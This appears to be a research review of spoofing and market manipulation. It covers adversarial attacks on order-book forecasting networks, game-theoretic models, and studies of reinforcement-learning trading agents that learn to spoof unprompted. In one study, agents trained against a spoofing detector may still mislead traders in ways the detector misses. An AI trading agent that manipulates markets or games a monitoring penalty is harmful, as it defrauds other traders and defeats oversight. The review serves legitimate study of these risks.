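In Linna and colleagues' tests, a market order shifted the forecast by 0.10 to 0.13. A new order that stayed in the book also shifted it, up for a buy order and down for a sell order. An order that was added and then deleted had much less effect, and almost none at the second-best price. This is only partly reassuring, because a spoofer makes the profitable trade while the false order is still in the book. The tests also did not include a search for the most damaging orders, so they do not show how the network would fare against an attack like Goldblum's.

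Recent studies have mostly moved from order-book attacks to other methods. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) had full access to a forecasting model and doubled the slope of its predicted price trend by altering the price history it received. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) and *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) plant false news for language models that trade.

### How far displayed orders move real prices

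Fabre and Challet used their network for cryptocurrency prices to estimate how one extra order would change its forecasts. They added a hypothetical limit order to moments from real Coinbase data and compared the forecasts for the next second with and without it. A large buy order near the best price raised the forecast, and a large sell order lowered it. The effect was strongest for orders of at least $50,000 within a few basis points of the best price. Bitcoin orders also shifted the forecast for ether, more clearly than ether orders shifted the forecast for bitcoin. Each estimate averaged only ten moments, and a changed forecast affects other traders only if programs act on it and the price moves.

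They then calculated whether each of the 88 million orders from four days in December 2024 would have helped a hypothetical spoofer who wanted to trade $100 of the coin on the other side of the book. Of the 8.6 million orders worth $4,500 or more, 31% would have helped the spoofer on average.

This does not mean that 31% of large orders were spoofing. Fabre and Challet could not see who placed the orders, and they count any order with an expected gain above zero. In their set-up, the spoofer mainly tries to avoid crossing the spread and paying a fee of 5 basis points, or five cents on $100. The network may also have been out of date because, unless one of the paper's dates is a misprint, its training data came from December 2022, two years before the orders it screened.

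Within a second of a large flagged order, the price had moved an average of 0.15 basis points in the order's direction, compared with 0.05 for other large orders. But the network may have flagged orders at moments when the price was about to move anyway. Almost none of the flagged orders were at the best price, where an order has the most influence but is also the most likely to trade. The large flagged orders were an average of 7.45 basis points away, compared with 4.06 for other large orders.

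In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) estimated the relationship directly for shares. They needed to decide how strongly displayed orders should move prices in a simulator they had built to test controls on trading programs, including language models. They used Nasdaq data for five stocks on 21 June 2012. For each second, they measured the imbalance at the three best prices on each side, then fitted a straight line relating it to the change in the mid-price over the next second.

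The slope was 0.48 half-spreads per unit of imbalance for Microsoft and 0.35 for Intel. For Apple it was 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an imbalance of 0.6, Microsoft's mid-price would be 0.29 half-spreads higher on average a second later, or about 0.14 cents with a one-cent spread. Buying at the ask and selling at the bid costs two half-spreads, so the average move covers about a seventh of that cost.

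The contrast with Apple depends on whether price moves are measured in cents or as a fraction of the spread. Apple's spread was several cents wide, so the same move in cents is a much smaller fraction of it. Measured in cents, the slopes for all five stocks lie between 0.13 and 0.24. A trader who has to pay the spread will care more about moves as a fraction of the spread.

These figures don't prove that displayed orders move the price, because market records never show what the price would have done without a particular order. Suppose a fund hears good news and places large buy orders, and the price rises a second later as others hear it too. The news caused both the imbalance and the rise, and a false buy order would reproduce only the imbalance. Nandi and colleagues accept that orders not meant to trade may move prices less than ordinary ones do. The same problem affects the networks of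 Fabre and Challet and of Linna and colleagues, because both learned from ordinary orders.

A live experiment with randomly timed orders could settle the question. Albers and colleagues placed 232,897 orders on Binance without regard to any signal, but they used the minimum size because they were studying what happened to the orders, not to the price. Repeating this with large orders that the researchers did not want filled would look much like spoofing. The best ask in Eidesvik Offshore fell after the Norwegian day trader's sell orders, but regulators choose cases that stand out, so this one may not be typical.

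Nandi and colleagues also tested whether orders cause price moves in ABIDES, a simulated market of 1,116 trading agents in which prices move only when the agents act. Every minute they placed orders one tick behind the best price, with a total size equal to that of the usual queue at the best price. After one second, the mid-price had moved 0.09 half-spreads in the direction of those orders, compared with an identical run without them. Orders six times as large moved it by the same amount, whereas Fabre and Challet's network predicts that larger orders have larger effects. Orders five ticks away barely moved the price in that time. Some of the effect near the best price may have come from the orders absorbing other agents' trades rather than from agents reading the order book.

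Nandi and colleagues used a search program to look for the most rewarding schedules of displayed orders in a simulator whose price response they had written themselves. In nearly all the set-ups, the schedules it found gained from moving the price but lost money overall because of the spread paid on their market orders. A trader who already needs to sell shares pays that spread with or without the displayed orders, so even a small improvement in the price is a gain for that trader.

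## A simulated market of spoofers and traders who read the book

The price predictors that Goldblum and colleagues attacked did not adapt. Real traders who lose money to false orders can read the order book differently or stop reading it, and if enough of them did, spoofing would no longer be profitable. Researchers have tested whether traders would respond this way by simulating markets in which they choose how to trade.

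### How the market works

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) simulated trading in a single asset. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) extended the work in a longer paper with the same main title. Random shocks push the asset's underlying value away from 100,000, and it tends to drift back. Trading stops after 10,000 time steps, and each unit is then worth the underlying value at that time.

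The market has 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Each arrives about once every 200 steps, gets a noisy estimate of the asset's underlying value and places an order to buy or sell one unit. The traders also have private reasons for wanting more or less of the asset, so both sides of a trade can gain. Economists call the total of these gains the surplus.

Some of the traders ignore the pattern of other people's orders. They estimate the asset's value, add a random profit margin and post the result. The others, the book readers, estimate from recent orders how likely an order at each price is to fill. For a buy order at price P, their formula is

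chance of filling = (B + S) / (B + S + R)

B is the number of recent buy orders at P or lower that traded, S is the number of recent sell orders at P or lower, and R is the number of recent buy orders at P or higher that failed to trade. R is included because if a higher bid failed, a lower one would probably fail too. An order that waits 200 steps without trading counts as a full failure, and one that waits less counts as a fraction of one. The reader chooses the price that maximises the product of its gain from a trade and the chance of getting one.

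The spoofer arrives at step 1,000 and keeps a buy order for 200 units one tick below the best bid, moving it whenever the best bid moves. The order never trades, because the other traders deal in single units and the spoofer reacts instantly. It is far larger than the usual total on each side of the book, which is about 12 units in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one.

Those 200 units enter the readers' formula as failed buy orders. Suppose a reader values a unit at 100,040 and is choosing between two bids. At 99,990, B is 3, S is 3 and R is 2, so the chance of filling is 75% and the expected gain is 50 × 0.75 = 37.5. At 100,000, B is 5, S is 4 and R is 1, so the chance is 90% and the expected gain is 36. The reader therefore bids 99,990. If the spoofer then shows 200 units at 99,995, R for the lower bid rises to 202, which cuts its chance of filling to 3% and its expected gain to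 1.4. The higher bid is above the false order, so its figures stay the same, and the reader now bids 100,000.

### Letting the traders choose

Wang and Wellman offered the traders seven strategies that ignore the order book and four that read it. They looked for Nash equilibria, in which no trader could earn more by changing only its own strategy. They began with markets where everyone used the same strategy and simulated what one trader would earn by using another. If the other strategy earned more, they added it, solved for a new candidate equilibrium and tested that in the same way. They ran each combination of strategies 20,000 times to average out luck.

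There are about 470 million ways to divide 28 traders among eleven strategies, so Wang and Wellman solved a four-player game instead. When one trader considers switching strategies, the other three players represent nine traders each. An equilibrium found this way might not hold if a twelfth strategy were added, which they consider the most important limit of their analysis.

They repeated the search in nine settings, varying the size of the shocks and how accurately traders could observe the underlying value. Without a spoofer, more than half of the 65 traders read the book in seven of the nine settings. Reading it usually helped the whole market. With 28 traders, small shocks and accurate observations, the market achieved 99% of the possible surplus, compared with 92% when nobody was allowed to read the book. Trade prices were also closer to the underlying value. Surplus was slightly higher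 without readers only in larger markets where traders' observations were very inaccurate.

### What the spoofer changed

Wang and Wellman then added the spoofer, kept every other trader's strategy the same, and compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the spoofer. Prices rose in every setting that had readers, but by less than 40 on average, or 0.04%. Even without spoofing, trade prices differed from the underlying value by roughly 90 to 200. The rise was larger with 28 traders than with 65. It tended to fade where most traders were not readers and to grow where most were, because each reader's higher bid reinforced the others' beliefs.

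In the smaller market, the readers lost an average of 184 between them, while the traders who ignored the book gained 19 by selling to misled buyers at higher prices. In the larger market, the readers lost 238 and the others gained 40. The spoofer did not trade in these runs, so nobody received the difference. Overpaying only moves money between traders, so total surplus can fall only if units go to traders who value them less or if worthwhile trades do not happen. The net loss was a little under 1% of surplus in the smaller market and about 0.5% in the larger one.

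In the test of the spoofer's profit, it bought one unit below 100,000, waited 1,000 steps and sold above 100,000. With 28 traders, it earned 201.8 without false orders and 206.1 with them. With 65 traders, it earned 46.3 without them and 50.5 with them. The false orders added only about 4 in each case, and most of the profit came from buying low and waiting.

Finally, they let the traders choose their strategies again, knowing that a spoofer was present. The table gives the results for six of the nine settings with 65 traders. A range means that the search found more than one equilibrium.

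| Shocks to value | Traders' view | Readers, no spoofer | Readers, with spoofer | Surplus, no spoofer | Surplus, with spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Clear | 71–95% | 70% | 43,010–43,157 | 42,868–42,993 |
| Small | Blurred | 79–83% | 80% | 43,086–43,249 | 42,961 |
| Small | Very blurred | 94% | 74–80% | 42,946 | 43,061–43,103 |
| Medium | Blurred | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
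| Large | Clear | 37% | 0% or 29% | 42,455 | 39,502 or 41,815 |
| Large | Blurred | 32–37% | 0% | 42,144–42,383 | 40,091 |

Most readers kept reading the book because it was still worth more to them than the spoofer cost them, so the spoofer could still mislead them. In the first four rows, surplus fell by less than 1% or rose slightly. Where everyone stopped reading, the false orders no longer affected anyone, but surplus was 5 to 7% lower than without a spoofer. In this model, spoofing does the most damage when it makes traders stop using a useful source of information. That conclusion is based on only two settings, and the search may have missed other equilibria in them.

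### Why a rational market maker still responds

The readers follow a fixed formula, so false orders may fool only crude traders. *Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) tests this idea with a market maker that makes no mistakes. It adds cancelled orders to Glosten and Milgrom's model, in which a market maker faces better-informed customers. The market maker knows how common spoofing is, and competition forces it to set its price at the asset's expected value, given the orders it has seen.

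The asset is worth either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and everyone learns which at the end. In Williams and Skrzypacz's numerical example, 70% of traders already know the value, and the rest buy or sell for unrelated reasons. Separately, 30% of traders are patient and can visit the market maker twice. The others can visit only once, and 60% of their orders are cancelled for innocent reasons, such as a client changing their mind.

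A patient trader who simply buys pays 0.70, because there is a 70% chance that a buyer knows the asset is worth 1. Alternatively, the trader can place a sell order, cancel it and then buy. The maker sees a cancelled sell order followed by a buy order, which has two possible explanations. If one spoofer sent both, the asset is worth 0.70 on average, as with any buyer. If two unrelated traders sent them, their opposite orders offset each other and the asset is worth 0 on average. The maker weighs the two:

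price = α × λ / (λ + ½ (1 − λ) β (1 − α²))

Here α is the share of informed traders, λ is the share of patient ones, all of whom spoof, and β is the chance of an innocent cancellation. The fraction after α is the probability that the maker is facing a spoofer. In the example it is 74%, so the price is 0.52. That is still 0.18 less than the maker would have charged without the sell order, even though it thinks the order was probably false.

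The model also implies that honest traders pay for this discount. Someone who buys after a stranger's innocent cancellation pays 0.52, rather than the 0 they would pay without spoofing, because the maker cannot tell an innocent cancellation from a spoofer's. The maker breaks even, so these buyers' overpayments exactly cover the spoofers' savings.

Spoofing also widens the spread. When the asset is really worth 1, the maker's average selling price falls from 0.77 in a market where patient traders do not spoof to 0.75 in one where they do, and its average buying price falls from −0.31 to −0.44. The spread grows by about 10%, and both prices are further from the asset's true value. Prices also become more volatile, because a false order pushes them the wrong way and they later move back.

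If few patient traders spoof, cancelled orders are mostly honest, so the maker trusts them and a spoofer saves almost the full 0.70. The saving shrinks as more traders spoof. If spoofing carries an expected penalty, more traders spoof until the saving no longer exceeds the penalty. Spoofing would fail completely if nobody ever cancelled an honest order. In a later presentation of the model, Williams and Skrzypacz (2022) point out that high-frequency traders cancel about 90% of their orders, so even honest traders' cancellations help hide spoofing.

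The model is much simpler than a real order book. Each trader deals in one unit, and the spoofer cancels before making the genuine trade, whereas real spoofers usually cancel afterwards. In the 2021 version, false orders also carry no risk of being filled. The 2022 version adds that risk, which reduces spoofing in the model.

### Liquidity

A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Williams and Skrzypacz predict that spoofing is most common when liquidity is intermediate. In their model, a market with few informed traders is very liquid, and the market maker hardly reacts to any order. When nearly everyone is informed, honest traders all want to trade in the same direction, so a sell order followed by a buy order looks suspicious.

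In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues added a market maker to Wang and Wellman's simulation. They varied liquidity by changing how close the maker's orders were to the asset's value and to each other. The spoofer kept a false buy order for 200 units in the book and offered one unit at a time for sale. In the most liquid of the nine markets, the best price for the spoofer to ask was 10 ticks above the estimated value, and it made frequent small gains. In the least liquid, the best price was 140 ticks above, so the spoofer sold less often but earned much more per sale and did more harm to the traders who read the book. Traders who ignored the book gained in all nine markets.

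The maker's orders protected readers in two ways. Its sell orders near the asset's value raised S in the readers' formula, which made modest bids look more likely to fill. They were also priced below the spoofer's sell order, so misled buyers traded with the maker first.

Speed helped spoofers more in liquid markets. A spoofer that could update its orders every 50 steps earned 34.5% more in the most liquid market than one that updated every 167 steps, but only 12.6% more in the least liquid. The slower spoofer's false orders were also more likely to trade.

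These results probably overstate how much market makers protect others. The maker in the simulation knows the asset's value and never reads the book. One that follows order-book imbalance would raise the price of its sell orders in response to the false bid, which would weaken both forms of protection. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) found no clear effect of liquidity, because the other conditions that make spoofing profitable may change with liquidity.

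### Who pays

The immediate loser is usually whoever trades with the spoofer. *Spoofing and its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Guan, 2022) describes a spoofer who uses false sell orders to buy at the bid, then false buy orders to sell at the ask. The spoofer earns the spread at the expense of the market makers on the other side. Since these are mostly high-frequency trading firms, Fox and colleagues see no serious unfairness in this and object instead to the effects that follow.

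False orders make large orders a less reliable warning of informed trading, so the market maker faces more adverse selection and widens its spread. It may widen the spread further to recover what it loses to spoofers, although Fox and colleagues are less sure of this because it might absorb those losses in its profits instead. Everyone who trades pays the wider spread. Higher trading costs also discourage people from researching what a company is worth, which makes its share price less accurate and raises its cost of capital.

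Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, looked for these effects in 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011. Their data included a code for each trader, so they could match a large cancelled order with a smaller order from the same trader on the other side of the market. To separate cause from effect, they used announcements of manipulation cases by the SEC, the American securities regulator. In the five days after an announcement, suspected spoofing fell in stocks that also trade in the United States, relative to stocks listed only in Canada.

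From this they estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in spoofing raises effective spreads, which measure what traders actually pay, by 65% and their measure of pricing error by 26%. Quoted spreads did not clearly change. The direction of these effects fits Williams and Skrzypacz's predictions, but the sizes are doubtful. The announcements reduced spoofing by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the 65% is a large extrapolation, and the plain correlation between spoofing and effective spreads gives an increase of 28%. Some of the announcements concerned other schemes, such as inflating the shares of tiny companies, and may have deterred other misconduct as well as spoofing.

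Their evidence on liquidity is mixed. Suspected spoofing was most common in stocks with intermediate trading volume, as Williams and Skrzypacz predict, but it generally increased with the effective spread.

### Whether traders learn to discount false orders

Wang and colleagues tested the common view that spoofing will fade as traders learn to counter it. They let traders who read the book ignore orders at the second-best price, where the spoofer places its false order. In a market with small shocks and a very blurred view, the spoofer reduced surplus from about 42,100 to 41,690 when everyone read the whole book. When everyone ignored the second-best price, surplus with the spoofer present was about 42,120. The readers lost little by ignoring that price, because the best prices carry most of the information. The spoofer could move its order further down the book, but it then had less effect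 on prices and earned less.

However, the search also found equilibria in the same market in which everyone kept reading the whole book and being misled, because no trader gained by being the only one to change. The defence also required traders to know where the false orders would be. Exchanges could hide the best few prices from everyone, but that would also deprive honest traders of useful information.

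In the Canadian data, traders made an average of 128 suspected spoofing attempts per stock per day. Only about five succeeded, meaning that the smaller order traded, and some of those orders would probably have traded anyway. The low success rate could mean that other traders discount most false orders, but it does not make spoofing unprofitable, because a failed attempt costs almost nothing.

Williams and Skrzypacz's model gives a reason why even experienced market makers would not fully discount cancelled orders. If they ignored these orders, spoofing would be unprofitable and traders would stop doing it. The remaining cancelled orders would then be honest and informative, so any market maker that started using them again would set better prices than its competitors, and spoofing that market maker would become profitable again.

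## A market-making algorithm that learns to manipulate unprompted

Wang and Wellman wrote the spoofer's strategy in their simulations themselves. A trading firm can instead use reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a reward such as trading profit. The firm chooses the reward but not the strategy, so the agent might learn to manipulate the market although nobody asked it to. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, works out when a market-making agent would do this. The latest version of their model is in García Arenas's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*.

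### States, actions and reward

The market maker in the model acts at fixed intervals, such as once a second. Its action depends on its inventory and on whether the order book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. The book counts as buy-heavy if the imbalance at the best bid and ask is above 1/3, and as sell-heavy if it is below −1/3.

The maker has seven possible actions. It can place a small order for one unit at the best bid or the best ask, place a large order at either price, buy or sell one unit immediately with a market order, or do nothing. A limit order that has not traded by the end of the interval expires.

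After each interval the maker receives

reward = trading gain − α × inventory²

In the model, the asset is worth the mid-price, so a filled limit order gains half the spread and a market order loses the same amount. The inventory aversion α sets the size of the inventory penalty, which quadruples when inventory doubles. The market maker maximises the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less.

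In the thesis, manipulation is a sequence of actions, and none of the seven actions is manipulative by itself. A maker that holds stock, and so would rather sell, manipulates by placing a large buy order and then a sell order in the next interval. A maker that is short does the reverse.

In the model, a large order has the same immediate payoff as a small one because it has the same chance of filling and at most one unit of it can trade. The only difference is that a large buy order makes the book buy-heavy in the next interval. So if the best strategy uses a large order, the maker must gain from that imbalance.

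Cartea and colleagues assume that training succeeds, meaning that the algorithm finds the best fixed rule for choosing an action in each state, and they prove what that rule looks like. Their result therefore doesn't depend on a particular learning method, but it applies only to methods that learn well enough to find that rule.

### The two conditions

The proof has two main conditions. A sell order at the ask must be more likely to fill than a buy order at the bid when the book is buy-heavy, and less likely when the book is sell-heavy. If both conditions hold and large orders reliably tilt the book, the best strategy involves manipulation for a range of levels of inventory aversion.

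To check the conditions, Cartea and colleagues used Nasdaq data for six stocks from April 2023. They added an imaginary order for one unit to the back of the queue and used the records to work out whether it would have traded within five seconds, one second or half a second. The one-second results for Apple were:

| State of the book | Sell order fills | Buy order fills |
|---|---|---|
| Sell-heavy | 10.5% | 22.0% |
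| Neutral | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Buy-heavy | 19.1% | 11.8% |

Apple meets the first condition, with 19.1% against 11.8%, and the second, with 22.0% against 10.5%, because other traders react to the imbalance. When Apple's book was buy-heavy, about 0.53 market orders to buy arrived per second, compared with 0.06 when it was sell-heavy. Buyers who expect the price to rise pay the ask instead of waiting, and their orders fill the maker's sell order.

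Both conditions held for all six stocks at all three intervals. The proof also assumes that each kind of order fills least often when the book is weighted toward that order's side, and more often when the book is neutral. Tesla violates this assumption at the one-second interval, but only by a hundredth of a percentage point.

The main proof in the 2023 paper assumed that a large order always tilts the book, and an extension required only that it do so often enough. García Arenas's main theorem uses this weaker condition and a version of another from the 2023 paper, that a sell order's chance of filling in a buy-heavy book must be close to a buy order's chance in a sell-heavy one. If large orders always tilt the book, 17 of the 18 combinations of stock and interval meet the second condition, all except Microsoft at half a second. Manipulation is still possible when a condition fails, because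 the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

### A maker that wants to sell

Suppose the maker holds one unit of Apple stock and the book is neutral. If it places a sell order now, the order has a 12.9% chance of filling within a second. If it first places a large buy order and the book becomes buy-heavy, its sell order in the following second has a 19.1% chance of filling. Meanwhile, the buy order has a 15.0% chance of filling, which would leave the maker with two units to sell.

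The comparison leaves out the second that the maker spent on the misleading order, when it could also have tried to sell. Given how Apple's book usually moves from one second to the next, two honest attempts have a combined chance of selling of about 25%, which is better than 19.1%. A maker that only wanted to sell its unit quickly would therefore not manipulate Apple's book at this speed.

Manipulation can still be profitable because the maker earns half the spread on every fill, including a fill of the misleading order. On the thesis's figures for Apple, a maker that does not mind holding inventory would trade in about 18% of seconds if it used only small orders and always chose the side more likely to fill. It would trade in about 20.5% of seconds if it alternated large buy orders and large sell orders, each of which tilted the book. That is roughly 13% more trades, each earning the same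 half-spread.

Cisco is different because its book changes state more slowly and the tilt has a larger effect on whether orders fill. A sell order there fills 1.5% of the time in a neutral book and 3.8% of the time in a buy-heavy one. Two honest attempts from a neutral book have a combined 3.1% chance of filling, so a misleading order followed by a single attempt sells faster, though there is a 1.5% risk that the misleading order fills.

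Cartea and colleagues also found these two motives when they solved the full model. They considered a maker that held two units, faced a sell-heavy book and acted every five seconds, and compared its future rewards with and without a fill of the misleading order. For Amazon, manipulation was optimal only when the maker was better off if the order filled. For Cisco, manipulation was also optimal over a range of inventory aversion in which the maker was better off if the order did not fill.

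The 2023 paper called both cases spoofing. In a later presentation of the work, *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) used the term only for the case in which the maker would prefer that the order not be filled. The distinction matters where legality depends on whether a trader intended to cancel.

### Inventory aversion and the spread

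A maker that holds two units incurs a penalty of 4α per interval, which rises to 9α if its misleading buy order fills. If α is small, the extra trades are worth that risk. As α increases, the best action for a maker with inventory moves through up to five stages: a small buy order, a large buy order, a large sell order, a small sell order and finally a market order to sell. Manipulation begins in the second stage. Above a certain α, the maker never manipulates because the risk of adding to its inventory is too great.

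This means a firm could make its algorithm less likely to manipulate by raising the penalty on inventory. A higher penalty would also make the algorithm a worse market maker, since market makers earn money by holding inventory for a while.

All the trading gains and losses in the reward are multiples of the spread, so the best strategy depends only on the ratio of α to the spread. Halving the spread changes the best strategy in the same way as doubling α. As the spread approaches zero, the range of α that leads to manipulation shrinks to zero. This is because, with no spread, a market order would sell the maker's stock immediately at no cost, while a misleading order that filled would add inventory and earn nothing.

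Real spreads cannot shrink that far because prices move in ticks. Cisco's spread was almost always one tick, the minimum, and Cisco still met the two main conditions. A smaller tick might reduce the incentive but would not remove it in this model.

### What the proof takes for granted

The fill rates come from real data, but the effect of the large order is an assumption. The order expires before the maker's next action, so the strategy works only if the book stays imbalanced afterwards. García Arenas argues that it would, because other traders react with a delay and because more buy orders than sell orders arrive when a book is buy-heavy. But those arrivals followed ordinary imbalances, which may have had other causes. In Linna and colleagues' tests, an order that appeared and vanished had much less effect on the network's forecast than one that stayed.

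Under the thesis's conditions, the proof applies at one-second intervals only if a large order produces the intended tilt at least 60% of the time in Apple and about 94% of the time in Cisco. The threshold is higher in Cisco because its book rarely swings from one extreme to the other by itself. The proof therefore depends most on the assumption that large orders produce the intended tilt in Cisco, which is also the stock where manipulation helps most with selling.

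The 19.1% figure has a similar weakness because it describes ordinary buy-heavy books, and a false order might not attract as many buyers. The model also moves the mid-price at random regardless of the imbalance, but a buy-heavy book usually precedes a price rise, so a maker that sells into it may be selling too cheaply. García Arenas replies that manipulation would be even more attractive if false orders moved prices, since the maker could then sell higher, but this is right only if displayed orders move prices by themselves.

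The limit of one unit per fill probably makes manipulation look safer than it is. Apple's queues averaged about 600 shares on each side, so a trader would need to add more than 600 to make a balanced book buy-heavy. An order at the back of the queue trades only once everything ahead of it has gone, and a seller large enough to reach it could take much more than one unit. When García Arenas allowed two units to fill in simulations for Amazon and Cisco, the algorithm still manipulated, but two units is a small fraction of an order that large. The algorithm also manipulated with a fixed closing time, a price trend and a choice of three price levels.

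Finally, an algorithm can learn to tilt the book only if its training includes the market's reaction to its orders. Recorded data cannot include that reaction, so the algorithm would have to learn in the live market, in a simulator that reacts, or from a model like this one, in which the researchers wrote the reaction into the rules.

### Two learning makers

Cartea and colleagues also simulated two makers in the same market, one with ten times the other's inventory aversion. Each maker based its choices on the state of the book and its own inventory, but not on its rival's inventory. A large order from either one unbalanced the book, and large orders on opposite sides cancelled out. In one version, the researchers trained each maker as if it were alone and then put the two together. In a second version, the makers kept learning after they were put together, using Q-learning, which keeps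 a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each state.

The table shows the average number of manipulative sequences in 50 one-second intervals for Amazon.

| Starting inventories | Maker | Alone | With rival, trained separately | With rival, after learning together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | More averse | 25.2 | 27.0 | 22.5 |
| 0 and 0 | Less averse | 29.3 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
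| 4 and 4 | More averse | 14.9 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| 4 and 4 | Less averse | 18.5 | 19.0 | 19.3 |
| 4 and −4 | More averse | 14.8 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
| 4 and −4 | Less averse | 18.8 | 19.4 | 18.2 |

This report reorders the "alone" figures because the published table seems to have them in the wrong columns. A maker on its own should behave the same way whichever rival it will later meet, but in the published table the more averse maker with four units manipulates 14.8 times in one column and 18.5 times in another. Similar mismatches appear in the results for the other stocks, and grouping the figures by maker removes these mismatches.

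Cartea and colleagues report that a second, separately trained maker increases manipulation in some settings and reduces it when both makers start with the same inventory. Regrouping the figures changes this result for Amazon, where the second maker slightly increases manipulation in all three settings. Each maker's large orders put the book into a heavy state more often, which gives the other more chances to use the tilt.

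They also conclude that makers that learn together learn to coordinate, with one placing large orders and the other taking advantage of them. The best evidence is the half-second results for Amazon with four units each. After the two makers had learned together, the more averse one almost stopped placing misleading orders, with its count falling to 1.2 from 14.5 alone. The less averse maker's count fell only from 17.4 to 15.2.

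Other results fit less well with the idea that the makers learned to coordinate. If they had, they should have cancelled out each other's large orders less often. At one-second intervals, such conflicts became less common for Cisco in two of the three settings, but more common for Amazon in all three. They were rare throughout, at under 5% of large orders. It is also unclear from the counts whether either maker earned more as a result. The makers did not communicate, so "coordination" here means only that their habits came to fit together.

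### Simulated traders that found manipulation

Cartea and colleagues' main result is a mathematical proof about a model, and their results for two market makers come from simulations. Other researchers have trained agents in simulated markets. None of these researchers observed an agent that a firm was using to trade.

The simulations differ in how much of the manipulation the researchers built in. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) builds in nearly all of it. Its trader holds two futures contracts in a rising market and tries to reach a target profit quickly. It moves around a small grid of portfolio levels, one of which is blocked because too few people are trading the contract it needs. Its nine actions are four honest trades, a manipulative version of each, and doing nothing. A manipulative trade moves the block to another position on the grid. In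 an illustration with index prices from 1995, manipulation earned more than either honest trading or holding the contracts. This model can show when manipulation is profitable, but not whether an agent would come up with it, because the manipulative trades are already among the actions it is given.

In 2020, Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm to search for profitable trading strategies in a simulated market. The algorithm tested many candidate strategies, kept the most profitable ones, and combined and altered them to make new candidates. It arrived at manipulation as its best strategy, although Mizuta had not designed it to manipulate.

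In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) used Q-learning to train a trading agent in the ABIDES market simulator. The simulated market had 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and ten fast traders who used it to predict prices. The agent could buy immediately, place a larger buy order slightly below the best bid, sell its holding, cancel its orders, move the buy order to follow the market, or do nothing. Its reward was its realised profit minus a small fee for each message to the exchange.

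With only three of these actions (buying, selling and doing nothing), the agent earned an average of $405 a day. With all six, it earned between about $24,000 and $121,000, depending on how large a buy order Byrd allowed. It bought shares, displayed large buy orders and sold after the book-reading traders had pushed up the price. A neural network that Byrd had trained to recognise spoofing gave the agent's behaviour an average score of 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.84 for a hand-written spoofing strategy and 0 for an honest one.

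Byrd describes the agent as discovering spoofing independently. It did have to find the right sequence of actions, and its reward didn't favour spoofing over any other source of profit. But Byrd had built the hand-written spoofing strategy from the same six actions, and had tested it first to make sure that spoofing was possible. Cartea and colleagues' market maker had similar help, since its available actions included a large order whose only use was to make the order book look unbalanced. A firm that gave its agent only small orders would remove this route to manipulation.

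The profits are also unrealistically high because the book-reading traders never adapted. When the agent used orders for 2,500 shares, nine of the ten book readers lost an average of about $757,000 each per day and kept trading the same way. The agent received less than 1% of what the book readers lost. Nearly all the rest went to the traders who ignored the book. Traders of this kind had also gained in Wang and Wellman's market.

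### Training an agent not to spoof

Byrd then used the spoofing detector to change how the agent learned. In one version, he reduced the reward for each profitable sale in proportion to the detector's score, so a sale that followed a sequence with a score of 0.8 earned a fifth of its usual reward. In the other, the reward stayed the same, but before each decision the program added each possible action in turn to the agent's last 19 actions, scored the resulting sequences, and made the agent less likely to choose the actions that looked most like spoofing.

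The first version lowered the average score to 0.07 and the second to 0.04. The corrected agents still earned about $20,000 and $22,000 a day, around a third of what the uncorrected agent earned in the same comparison. They also avoided its occasional very large losses, which Byrd suspects came from false orders that traded by accident. He concludes that the corrected agents made good profits without learning to spoof.

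The other traders' results cast doubt on this. When the agent could only buy, sell or do nothing, the average book-reading trader lost less than $2,000 a day. With the corrected agents, the average loss was about $84,000 to $86,000. That is much closer to the average loss of about $119,000 with an uncorrected agent that used 750-share orders and earned about $24,000. The corrected agents may have been misleading the same traders in a way the detector missed.

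The detector's design makes this plausible. Byrd trained it on a hand-written spoofer, and it identified that spoofer's orders so well that he could drop two of its four inputs. The final version used only whether each action was an order or a cancellation, and whether it was on the buy or sell side. It ignored price and size, so a corrected agent could still display very large orders as long as its sequence of orders and cancellations looked different from the spoofer's. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only prevent behaviour that the detector recognises, and suggests using several detectors together.

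## Agents that profit by moving the price with real trades

The agents that Byrd trained and those that Cartea and colleagues modelled used large displayed orders to influence other traders. An agent can also move prices by trading, as the two Norwegians did by hand. Whether this is profitable depends on how much the price responds to trades of different sizes and how long the response lasts.

### Why a large order moves the price

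A fund that wants 300,000 shares will rarely find that many for sale at the lowest asking price. Its purchases use up the cheapest sell orders, so it pays more for the rest. Other traders may also raise their prices, because someone who buys that much may know something they don't. Funds therefore split a large order into many small ones and spread them over time. The simplest schedule is to trade equal amounts at regular intervals (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025, *When AI Trading Agents Compete*).

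Models usually divide market impact into two parts. The temporary part is the extra amount the fund pays to trade immediately, and it affects only that trade. The lasting part changes the price that everyone faces afterwards. Measured impact tends to fall between the two, fading slowly after the order ends. In a simulated market, Jafree and colleagues fitted this curve to the share of the peak impact that remains:

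share remaining = z^(1−β) − (z − 1)^(1−β)

Here z is the time since the order began divided by the order's duration, and β was 0.168. The curve implies that 78% of the impact remains when the time since the order ended equals that duration, and 57% remains when it is nine times as long.

The size of the impact roughly follows a square-root rule:

impact = c × σ × √(Q / V)

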